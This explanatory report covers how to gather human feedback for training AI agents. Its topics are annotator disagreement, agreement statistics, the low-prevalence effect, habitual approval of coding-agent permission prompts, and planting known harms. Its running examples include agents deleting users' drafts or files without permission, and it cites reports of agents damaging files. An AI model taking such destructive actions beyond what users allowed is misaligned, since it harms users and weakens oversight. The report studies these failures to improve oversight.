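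Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get the benefit of free text without asking people to write it, by having a language model turn the other kinds of feedback into full sentences. This worked for replaced words, raising Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%. When the language model had only a yes or no, it invented plausible details that were often wrong, and Video-LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65% to 26%. A drop this large would also make sense if Video-LLaVA had been copying the verdict, because the rewriting replaced the verdict with an invented description.

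### When to ask for a critique

Written critiques are most worthwhile for harmful examples that took a long time to find. If a reviewer spends 33 hours finding one unwanted deletion, a five-minute explanation adds about 0.25% to the time. The reviewer can mark every harmless session "yes" and write only about the harmful one.

A critique is also useful when a "no" could have many causes, as in a session with fifty commands. It also helps when the annotator can state a rule that covers situations the agent hasn't reached, such as "Keep clear of anything breakable," which applies to glasses and lamps as well as vases. But if the annotator sees a single action, such as "move forward" with a vase ahead, the reason for rejecting it is usually obvious, and the annotator could reject several more actions in the time it takes to type a sentence.

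Written critiques lose much of this advantage when annotators are tired. Writing "bad answer" takes longer than clicking "no" and gives no more information. A model asked to rewrite the answer then has to guess what was wrong, much as the language model did when it had only a yes or no. A mistaken critique can also do more damage than a mistaken verdict. A wrong "no" mislabels one action, whereas Stephan and colleagues' method would turn one wrong sentence into a set of misleading preference pairs.

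Even rested annotators may write critiques that don't help. Scheurer and colleagues trained a model that beat the existing one with 100 critiques in 2022, but 100 were not enough in 2023. They suspect this was because they had written the first set themselves and had often described what the improved summary should include, while the hired annotators' comments in the second set were more varied. Annotators should therefore say what the agent ought to have done as well as what it did wrong. A comment such as "It should have listed the files and asked which to delete" gives the model specific content for an improved response.

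Developers can ask for written critiques at the start of a session and switch to corrections or verdicts when the comments get shorter or vaguer. The right moment will vary, so checking the comments is better than relying on the 75-clip mark from one experiment. Annotators should also be free to leave the comment box empty, because a plain "no" is better training data than a sentence written only to fill the space.

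## When annotators disagree about what is harmful

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a folder and the agent deletes some old drafts. One annotator approves the session and another rejects it. The first annotator may have missed the deletion in a long log. The instructions may forbid "unauthorised deletions" without explaining whether a request to tidy up counts as permission. Or they may leave the decision to the annotators, and the second cares more about losing old drafts.

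*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) calls these three causes operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Training and quality checks reduce operational failures, and clearer wording reduces policy ambiguity. When people's values differ, someone has to decide whose views the agent should follow. The last two causes overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. If the developer adds "a request to tidy up is not permission to delete", the rule becomes clear, but some annotators will still think it is wrong.

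The item being labeled can also cause disagreement, as *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) points out for toxic online comments. If the log ends before showing whether the agent backed up the drafts, two careful annotators may guess differently.

### Why 90% agreement can mean a low kappa

Suppose two annotators each review the same 100 sessions.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
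| A: harmful | 1 | 5 |
| A: harmless | 5 | 89 |

They agree on 90 sessions. But each annotator labels only 6% of sessions harmful, so they would agree on most sessions even if they handed out those labels at random. The expected agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.7%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11

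If each annotator had instead labelled half the sessions harmful and they had still disagreed on ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8.

The low figure reflects a real problem, because the annotators agreed on flagging only one of the 11 sessions that at least one of them flagged. Some researchers use measures that are less sensitive to rarity. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), for example, adds Gwet's AC2 to account for skewed ratings of how harmful AI models' answers are. For the table above, AC2 would be about 0.89, mainly because the annotators agree about so many harmless sessions. A developer trying to prevent a rare harm should look at how many flagged sessions the annotators agree on, as well as any single score.

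A developer can learn very little from kappa when almost no items are harmful. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four annotators label the same 158 segments of Punjabi songs. For casteism, kappa was −0.0016. A single "yes" among the 632 labels would produce that value, even though pairs of annotators would agree 99.7% of the time. For harmful religious content, every label was the same, so kappa could not be calculated.

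If one coding session in a thousand contains a harmful deletion, a random sample of 158 sessions has only about a 15% chance of including one. To measure agreement about the deletions, a developer has to add harmful sessions to the sample on purpose. The resulting kappa will be higher than at the natural rate, even if the annotators are no better at spotting harm.

### Agreement on verdicts and severity ratings

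Most studies of agreement about harm cover content moderation, chatbots and generated images, not agents that take actions. Researchers measure agreement with kappa and related statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. For all of them, 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean poor agreement, but values from different statistics are only roughly comparable.

DICES, from Google Research, is one of the largest collections of safety verdicts. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers excluded 19 people for poor-quality work, leaving 104. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" meant that the annotator had judged the conversation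 unsafe. The majority verdict still differed from that of safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In most of those cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. A second set has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 annotators each, from India and the United States.

DIVE, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?*, is a similar resource for severity ratings. It covers 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. The 637 annotators each rated about 50 images on a five-point scale of harm. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to people describing mental health problems. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) reports yes-or-no judgments of toxicity by students who had completed three rounds of training.

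| Format | Material | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (Kaur and colleagues) | 158 song segments | 4 | 0.65 |
| Severity (Kaur and colleagues) | The same 158 segments | The same 4 | 0.57 |
| Yes or no (*Something Just Like TRuST*) | Toxic text | Trained students | 0.56 |
| Severity (Rastogi and colleagues) | 1,000 images | 637 | 0.24 |
| Severity of harm (Jafari and colleagues) | 360 chatbot answers | 3 psychiatrists | 0.19 |

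Annotators appear to agree more on verdicts than on severity ratings, but much of the gap comes from differences in the material they judged. Rastogi and colleagues, for example, deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier annotators. The song segments give the fairest comparison because the same people judged the same segments in both formats, and the difference there is small. The type of harm affected agreement more than the format did. On yes-or-no questions about the songs, kappa was 0.84 for profanity and 0.50 for references to gangs.

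The images in DIVE also have judgments in a second format. Five annotators trained in safety policy had previously called each image safe, unsafe or unsure. Their majority verdict was "unsafe" for 24% of the images, and they missed many that the more diverse group considered biased. But different people gave the verdicts and the ratings, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the annotators.

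Agreement also varies with the AI model. When judging how clearly each model explained its limits, the psychiatrists disagreed more about GPT-5 than about the three other models. A developer should therefore measure agreement again after changing the agent.

### Why rankings can look more reliable

There are few good figures for how well annotators agree when ranking harm, partly because the usual measures of agreement don't suit rankings. In *Ruddit* (2021), annotators compared Reddit comments in groups of four to place them on a scale of offensiveness. When two comments were about equally offensive, disagreement helped show that they belonged close together on the scale. *Ruddit* therefore split the judgments randomly into halves, produced a ranking from each, and checked how closely the two matched. It treats a correlation above 0.8 as substantial reliability. This test shows whether another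 set of judgments would produce a similar ranking, which can happen even when individual annotators often disagree.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares pairwise choices with individual scores, though for beauty rather than harm. Annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when based on pairwise choices and at 0.71 to 0.87 when based on scores. Scoring habits varied widely. One annotator averaged 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

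Comparisons remove differences in annotators' scoring habits, but they can also hide disagreement about what counts as harmful, because a ranking sets no threshold for harm. Two annotators can rank four coding sessions identically even if one finds all of them acceptable and the other finds none acceptable.

### Finding out why people disagree

A long series of yes-or-no verdicts can reveal an annotator's reasons, though a single verdict can't. Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES verdicts to reconstruct each annotator's rules. First, a language model listed features of each conversation, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". A program then found combinations of these features that predicted when an annotator would answer "unsafe". Finally, the researchers compared each person's rules with rules learned from the experts' labels.

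Some annotators mistakenly rejected conversations because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others rejected replies that changed the subject instead of refusing, or that asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover either case.

To test the method, the researchers told a language model to label data as two imaginary annotators, one who accepted content about weapons and one who accepted content about drugs. The method recovered this difference from the labels. But with real people, the method needs a lot of data. Each DICES annotator judged 350 conversations at a median of two minutes each, which is nearly 12 hours of work. The researchers still had to decide whether an unusual rule was a mistake or a reasonable reading of the instructions.

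Severity ratings show how strongly people disagree, but a low rating can have many causes. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, examined 5,372 comments that the DIVE annotators had left with their ratings. Twenty-eight people marked an image from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping" as violent, and four marked it as not harmful. Some wrote that they saw blood, while others pointed out that the prompt described paint. Telling annotators whether to judge the image alone or with the prompt might have settled much of this disagreement.

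Other comments concerned image quality. One annotator took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a similar distortion as harmless. The list of harms had no option for such distortions.

Annotators left comments on only 16.8% of ratings, though, and a third of annotators wrote none. Oesterling and colleagues also warn that people cannot always report accurately how they reached a decision, so some explanations may be rationalisations.

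DIVE includes a cheaper option, a short list on which annotators who answered "unsure" could indicate whether the image was unclear or they lacked the cultural knowledge to judge it. A developer could add a similar list to every rejection of a coding session, with options such as "the log is unclear" and "the instructions don't cover this". The same could be done for rankings, which don't otherwise record the annotator's reasons.

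The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study practised with the scoring guide together for 90 minutes, yet their agreement on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" was only 0.09. This was one of their sharpest disagreements, and interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with each psychiatrist explained it. One gave high scores only when the chatbot stated that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the chatbot recommended professional help and did not claim to provide therapy.

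The scoring guide combined several questions, so the researchers go too far when they describe this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. If asked separately, the psychiatrists could probably have agreed on whether an answer stated that it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional help. They would still have disagreed about how much each one matters, but a developer could have seen exactly where they disagreed.

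The annotators' harm ratings are harder to interpret because the paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor in one place but treats higher harm scores as more harmful in another. If the annotators were also unsure whether a high score meant more or less harm, some of their disagreement about harm was error.

### What disagreement costs

The simplest remedy is to collect more judgments and average them. If r is the reliability of one annotator's judgments, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the number needed for an average with reliability 0.8:

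judgments per item = 4 × (1 − r) / r

With the agreement figures above as r, the yes-or-no judgments of songs would need three annotators per segment, the DIVE ratings 13 per image, and the psychiatrists' severity ratings 18 per answer. Even at two minutes per rating, one answer would take 36 minutes of psychiatrists' time. DIVE annotators were paid $22.50 each, or about $14 per image for the annotators whose ratings were kept.

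Comparing groups costs even more. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) collected ratings of 25,500 comments from three groups: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and people in neither group. Each group gave five ratings per comment, for a total of 382,500, three times as many as one group would have given.

Another remedy is adjudication, in which people re-examine the disputed items and settle on a label. The two annotators in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) both labelled 45 AI answers for safety and resolved their differences by discussion. In the example with 100 coding sessions, two people who each read every session for two minutes would spend 400 minutes in total. Discussing the ten disputed sessions for five minutes each would take another 100 minutes between them, adding 25% to the paid time. This is usually worth paying for when harm is rare. In the example, ten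 of the 11 sessions that anyone flagged are in dispute, so a developer who discarded them to save money would keep only one possible example of harm.

A tie-breaking rule is cheaper. When the four song annotators split two to two, Kaur and colleagues labeled the segment toxic. This reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. However, only 158 of the 2,396 segments had more than one annotator, so nobody could tell whether a second person would have disagreed about the other 93%.

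Collecting more judgments and adjudicating disagreements work best when the disagreements come from mistakes. When annotators have different standards, averaging can produce a label that none of them would choose. For example, one psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4 for boundaries, and a colleague gave 163 of them a 2. Averaging the two scores would give those 163 answers a 3.

The same thing happens with rankings. Suppose 60% of annotators firmly prefer that a robot break a cheap vase to save time, and 40% firmly prefer that it go around. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula will learn a score difference of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of breaking it, which is a weak preference that none of the annotators hold. The model would learn the same difference from one indecisive annotator who chose the shortcut 60% of the time. If the robot then always picks the path with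 the higher score, it will break the vase every time, and the 40% will have no effect on what it does.

### Noise or information?

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. They write detailed rules, train annotators to follow them, and settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote. The case for this is strong when annotators misread the task, as some did in DICES. Written rules also give the developer an explicit standard that other people can read and criticise. An agent that follows one clear rule about deletions is easier to predict than one trained on a mixture of opinions.

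Training does not guarantee agreement, however. The students in *Something Just Like TRuST* reached an agreement score of 0.56 after three rounds, while scores for earlier datasets of toxic text ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. Because the texts differed, these figures can't show how much the training helped.

Other researchers, often called perspectivists, think many disagreements reflect people's different experiences. They keep every annotator's label and may train models to predict the range of answers. In DIVE, the probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. It was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with White annotators, and only 0.503 between the youngest and oldest age groups.

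These differences are modest, but they can change which images a developer blocks. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews in which five people from one group and five from outside it rated each image. Out of 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that the other annotators would pass. A majority vote among mostly White annotators could let those images through. When annotators were asked to estimate how harmful other people would find an image, the gap narrowed to 0.52 between women and men and to 0.53 between Black and White annotators.

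With the perspectivist approach, it is hard to decide which disagreements to keep. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreements from those caused by errors or poor task design. Demographic groups are also a crude guide to what any one person thinks.

For an agent, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Annotators who are wrong about whether a command deleted the drafts need correcting, but whether a cleaner folder was worth the loss is a matter of judgment. A developer can correct the factual mistakes first, then clarify the instructions, and treat any remaining disagreement as a possible difference in values. Keeping each annotator's original label costs almost nothing and lets the developer revisit the decision later.

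### Asking annotators to draw on their own experience

How annotators prepare can also change how much they disagree. In *Activating the Annotator* (October 2026), Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed asked 104 people to each rate ten of 30 social media posts about immigration, religion or gender, from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The researchers wrote posts that could pass as ordinary opinion but might seem hostile to people with relevant experience.

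Before labelling, 60 of the participants read a short story about a related dispute and talked to a chatbot about their own experiences. A language model turned the conversation into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling.

| | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| "Not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
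| "Clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Variety of labels per post (entropy) | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same label and 2.32 bits when all five labels are equally common. The preparation also changed people's explanations. In a sample of 240 explanations, about half of those from prepared annotators drew on the annotator's own experience or knowledge, compared with a fifth of the others.

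Munir and colleagues consider two explanations for the higher harm ratings. The preparation may have helped people notice real harm, or it may have hinted that the researchers wanted higher ratings. They treat the greater variety of labels as the main evidence against the second explanation, but it is weak evidence. Labels in the unprepared group leaned towards "not harmful", so if everyone had moved slightly up the scale, the labels would also have spread more evenly and entropy would have risen. The posts about gender are better evidence because their average rating barely changed while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, although only 24 people labelled them.

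The median session took 51 minutes with preparation and 44 without. A developer who wants a wider range of views could therefore try preparation with only a moderate increase in session time, but would need an unprepared comparison group to see how much the preparation itself changed what annotators judged harmful.

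## Why people miss rare harms and approve by habit

Annotators can all agree and still be wrong. If three people review a long coding session and each overlooks the deleted drafts, they will all agree that the session was harmless. Shared mistakes like this are more likely when a harm is rare, because people who seldom see harmful items tend to answer "harmless" more often, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect.

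### What rarity does to people's answers

The low prevalence effect became known through studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

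Experts also miss rare targets in their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the usual workload of 14 breast radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, at 50% prevalence, and missed 12%. They knew the second reading was a study, so prevalence wasn't the only difference, but they presumably tried at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

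The rarity of each kind of harm also affects whether people notice it. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An annotator who often sees leaked passwords may therefore still overlook a deleted folder if deletions are rare.

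*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people demand more evidence before reporting a target, but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other things.

This is a sensible way to avoid mistakes overall. Suppose an annotator mentally scores how suspicious each coding session looks. Harmless sessions average 0 and harmful ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the threshold that produces the fewest total mistakes.

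| Share of sessions that are harmful | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 99% | almost 0 |

When 10% of sessions are harmful, raising the annotator's threshold for flagging harm from 1.0 to 2.1 cuts mistakes from 16 to 7 per 100 sessions, even though the annotator then misses most of the harm. When one session in a thousand is harmful, an annotator who always answers "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time. A developer who pays annotators for accuracy therefore rewards them for missing rare harms.

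Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. Some experiments have found the opposite shift when people sort items into categories one at a time without feedback: they widen their idea of the rare category. An annotator who rarely sees a real threat might start to flag rude remarks as threats. Developers therefore need to measure which way their annotators are drifting. The average shift may also be smaller than published estimates, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign of publication bias.

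### When adding voters makes things worse

Majority voting is the usual protection against individual mistakes, but it can fail when the voters share a bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. The researchers then simulated majority votes with one, three, five and seven students per image, and the miss rate rose as they added voters.

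If each person has a probability p of spotting a cancerous cell, the probability that at least two out of three spot it is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting lowers the miss rate only when each voter is right more than half the time. If each voter is right with probability p = 0.489, a majority of three is right with probability 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484, so the miss rate rises slightly, from 51.1% to 51.6%. With seven voters it would be about 52.4%. With p = 0.7, roughly the radiologists' success rate in the clinic, a majority of three is right with probability 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, and the miss rate falls from 30% to 21.6%.

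The formula also assumes that every harmful item is equally hard to spot. Suppose the 70% average comes from easy items that 90% of people spot and an equal number of hard ones that 50% spot. Three voters then catch 97% of the easy items but still only 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 73.6% instead of 78.4%.

A developer can catch more harmful items with the same three people by taking a second look at anything that even one of them flags. If each person has a p = 0.489 chance of flagging a harmful item and they make their mistakes independently, at least one of the three will flag it 87% of the time. This also produces more false alarms. If each person wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, about 14% of harmless items will need a second look.

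### Changing the feedback and the question

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The task was again to spot cancerous cells. The researchers treated two thirds of the images as unlabelled, and 20% of these were cancerous. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after responding. Their responses to these images determined their place on the leaderboard.

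The researchers varied two things. Either 20% of the known images were cancerous, the same share as in the rest, or 50% were. People either answered yes or no, or used a slider to give the probability that a cell was cancerous. Each person worked in only one of the four conditions.

When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed around 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. At 50%, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of mistake were much closer to balanced. The unlabelled images were the same in both cases, so a developer can shift annotators' threshold for flagging harm by changing the share of harmful examples among the known items, without finding any more harm in the real data.

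The slider made little difference to individual miss rates, but it helped when the researchers combined nine people's answers per image. In the 20% condition, the combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells, while the averaged slider probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging probabilities preserves the difference between "certainly harmless" and "probably harmless, but I'm not sure", which yes-or-no answers lose.

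The researchers then corrected the probabilities using the known images. The correction is

ln(new / (1 − new)) = α × ln(old / (1 − old)) + β

where α and β are the values that best match the known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately backfired in the 20% condition, raising the individual miss rate to 58%. But when the researchers averaged those answers and corrected the averages as well, the miss rate fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%.

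The second correction worked because the group consistently guessed too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. With α = 2 and β = 2.25, the correction raises an average of 36% to 75%, which counts as cancerous, but raises an average of 10% only to 11%, which still counts as harmless.

Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The models largely reproduced the pattern of mistakes in their labels. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% condition missed 24% of cancerous cells, slightly below the 28% miss rate in the labels themselves. The models trained on the fully corrected labels had the lowest miss rate in that condition. However, every model's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels, so a developer who relies on the probabilities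 should correct the model's output too.

Probability answers also let the developer choose the threshold. Someone answering yes or no has to decide how suspicious a session must be to count, and the rarity of harm distorts that decision. With probabilities, the developer can send every session rated above, for example, 10% for a second review, and change that cutoff later without collecting new answers.

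The method is harder to use when only one coding session in a thousand is harmful. DiagnosUs had 116 images known to be cancerous. To get 116 harmful sessions at that rate, a developer would need 116,000 sessions whose correct labels are known. The developer would have to include a much higher share of harmful sessions in the known set and then lower the corrected probabilities, because a correction learned where harm is common overstates the probability of harm where it is rare.

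### Approving agents by habit

Many coding agents ask users for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each answer approves or rejects a real action, so the answers could serve as training data without extra labeling work, but most of them are approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

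Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

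Anthropic published this result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers had no files of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and that may have made them more careful too. The decline during the session is consistent with Shahriari and colleagues' finding that labelling quality fell within half an hour.

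In Anthropic's usage data, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from checking each action to watching and stepping in, so they give occasional corrections instead of constant approvals.

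Habitual approval is also common among people who are careful in other ways. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often did this, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The results are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

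*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without an approval prompt. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

### How little a click tells the learner

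Suppose one prompt in 100 is for a dangerous command, and users approve 97% of all prompts but catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 are dangerous, and users approve 864 of them. They approve 97,000 prompts in total, so 0.89% of the approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% before review. A reviewer who caught 90% of the dangerous commands would reduce this to 0.1%.

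Training on these clicks could do real damage. In the example, users approved dangerous commands more than six times as often as they rejected them. A penalty function trained on the log would learn that people usually allow such commands.

Rejections are more informative, but they don't reliably indicate harm, because people say no for many other reasons. In the same example, only 136 of the 3,000 rejections (4.5%) concern a dangerous command. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that a rejection doesn't show whether the user objects to one command or to the whole approach. As with disputed verdicts, it would help to let users tick reasons on a short list.

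A developer who wants approvals for training should therefore collect them separately, from people whose job is to judge the action and who aren't rushing to finish another task. Clicks from ordinary use can still help identify sessions worth examining, especially those where the user rejected an action.

### Planting known harms

One way to counter the prevalence effect is to mix items known to be harmful into the annotators' work. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags and telling the screener afterwards that the weapons were fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for letters that appeared in only a small share of displays. Adding 50 displays with a known target made the students better at finding the real targets, and false alarms stayed very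 rare.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both a T and an O, but the planted displays all contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. In a later experiment, detection of the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planting examples of deleted folders may therefore not help annotators notice leaked passwords, so a developer needs to plant examples of every harm that matters.

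Planting targets worked even without feedback on them, apparently because it made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a planted target can't change the expectations of someone who overlooks it.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports less encouraging results. Volunteers searched for simulated tumours and letters under two systems. In one, two people checked each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked images that included enough planted targets to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. Planting seemed to increase both detections and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. In the letter task, people also took 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under the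 two-person system.

When a harm is rare, catching more cases of it may be worth many more false alarms. If the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 10%, a reviewer who checks 1,000 coding sessions will wrongly flag 70 more. Rechecking them at two minutes each takes 2 hours 20 minutes, while finding another deletion to replace one the reviewer missed takes about 33 hours.

Planting known harmful sessions adds fairly little work if the developer aims for a modest harmful share. Adding 110 of them to 1,000 real sessions raises the harmful share from 0.1% to 10% and increases the reading by 11%. Reaching 50% would take 998 planted sessions and double the reading. The developer can reuse the same planted sessions for every annotator. It's better to spread them out than to show them in short bursts, because Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen items.

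Planted items also show how often each annotator misses harm, which agreement scores cannot. With few planted items, the estimate is rough. If someone misses 6 of 20 planted deletions, the true miss rate could be from about 12% to 54%. Planting also changes how people work, so the result describes their performance with planted items present. Epping and colleagues recommend measuring performance on a separate set with the natural share of harm.

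Experimenters have also reduced misses by falsely telling people they had overlooked a target, as Caruso and colleagues describe. Doing this to annotators would be dishonest and would teach them that harmless items are harmful.

### Fewer prompts, breaks and a different question

People scrutinise some requests more closely than others. Anthropic's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and are easier to understand, but many people who reject a plan probably just want the work done differently. An approved plan can still lead to harm, because "tidy the folder" can look harmless until the agent chooses which files to delete.

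*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates sessions in which each approval prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next. It finds that fewer prompts reduce successful attacks only when the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter. The simulation assumes a level of fatigue, so it can't show how many prompts are too many. In practice, an agent could read files without asking and ask before it deletes anything it didn't create.

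What an approval prompt shows also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in existing products give the raw command on a single line, which people without technical knowledge usually can't judge. A prompt could instead describe the effect, such as "This will permanently delete 312 files outside the project." Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. But careful developers may inspect changes and review commands closely anyway, so this doesn't prove that showing changes makes anyone more careful.

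Breaks and rotation between tasks have the weakest support. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. Their main finding suggests that rest could help, but the evidence is indirect because they studied wandering attention, not work schedules. Even if rotation kept Anthropic's testers as alert as they were at the start of a session, they would still miss about 83% of the dangerous commands.

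| Remedy | Where it can be used | How |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful items | Approvals, corrections, rankings, critiques | Replay a recorded session that contains the harm, or include it among the alternatives |
| Probability answers | Approvals; rankings if people also rate each alternative | Ask how likely it is that the action did damage |
| Fewer, clearer prompts | Approvals and corrections while the agent works | Ask before actions that are hard to undo, and show their effects |
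| Breaks and rotation | All five kinds | Change tasks before attention fades |

Corrections need these protections most, because doing nothing counts as approval from the person supervising the agent. If their attention wanders while the agent deletes a folder, the log looks the same as if they had watched and approved. Demonstrations carry less of this risk because the annotator isn't looking for the agent's mistakes, but someone who doesn't notice the vase can still demonstrate a path through it.

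Changing the question may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in another study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. The equivalent for a coding session is to ask, "Which of these fifty commands is the most dangerous?" This only ranks the commands, so it doesn't show whether even the worst one did any harm. But it makes the annotator look for the deletion, and a second person can then judge that one command.

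## Finding enough examples of a rare harm

If an agent causes a particular harm once in 10,000 runs, even a reviewer who never misses it has to review about a million randomly chosen runs to find 100 examples.

| Time to review one run | Hours per harmful run | Hours for 100 harmful runs | Working years (2,000 hours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 14 | 1,389 | 0.7 |
| 30 seconds | 83 | 8,333 | 4 |
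| 2 minutes | 333 | 33,333 | 17 |

Judging the examples takes far less time than finding them. Even a five-minute critique of each of the 100 harmful runs would take just over 8 hours. For a harm this rare, a developer saves far more time by finding examples faster than by choosing quicker feedback.

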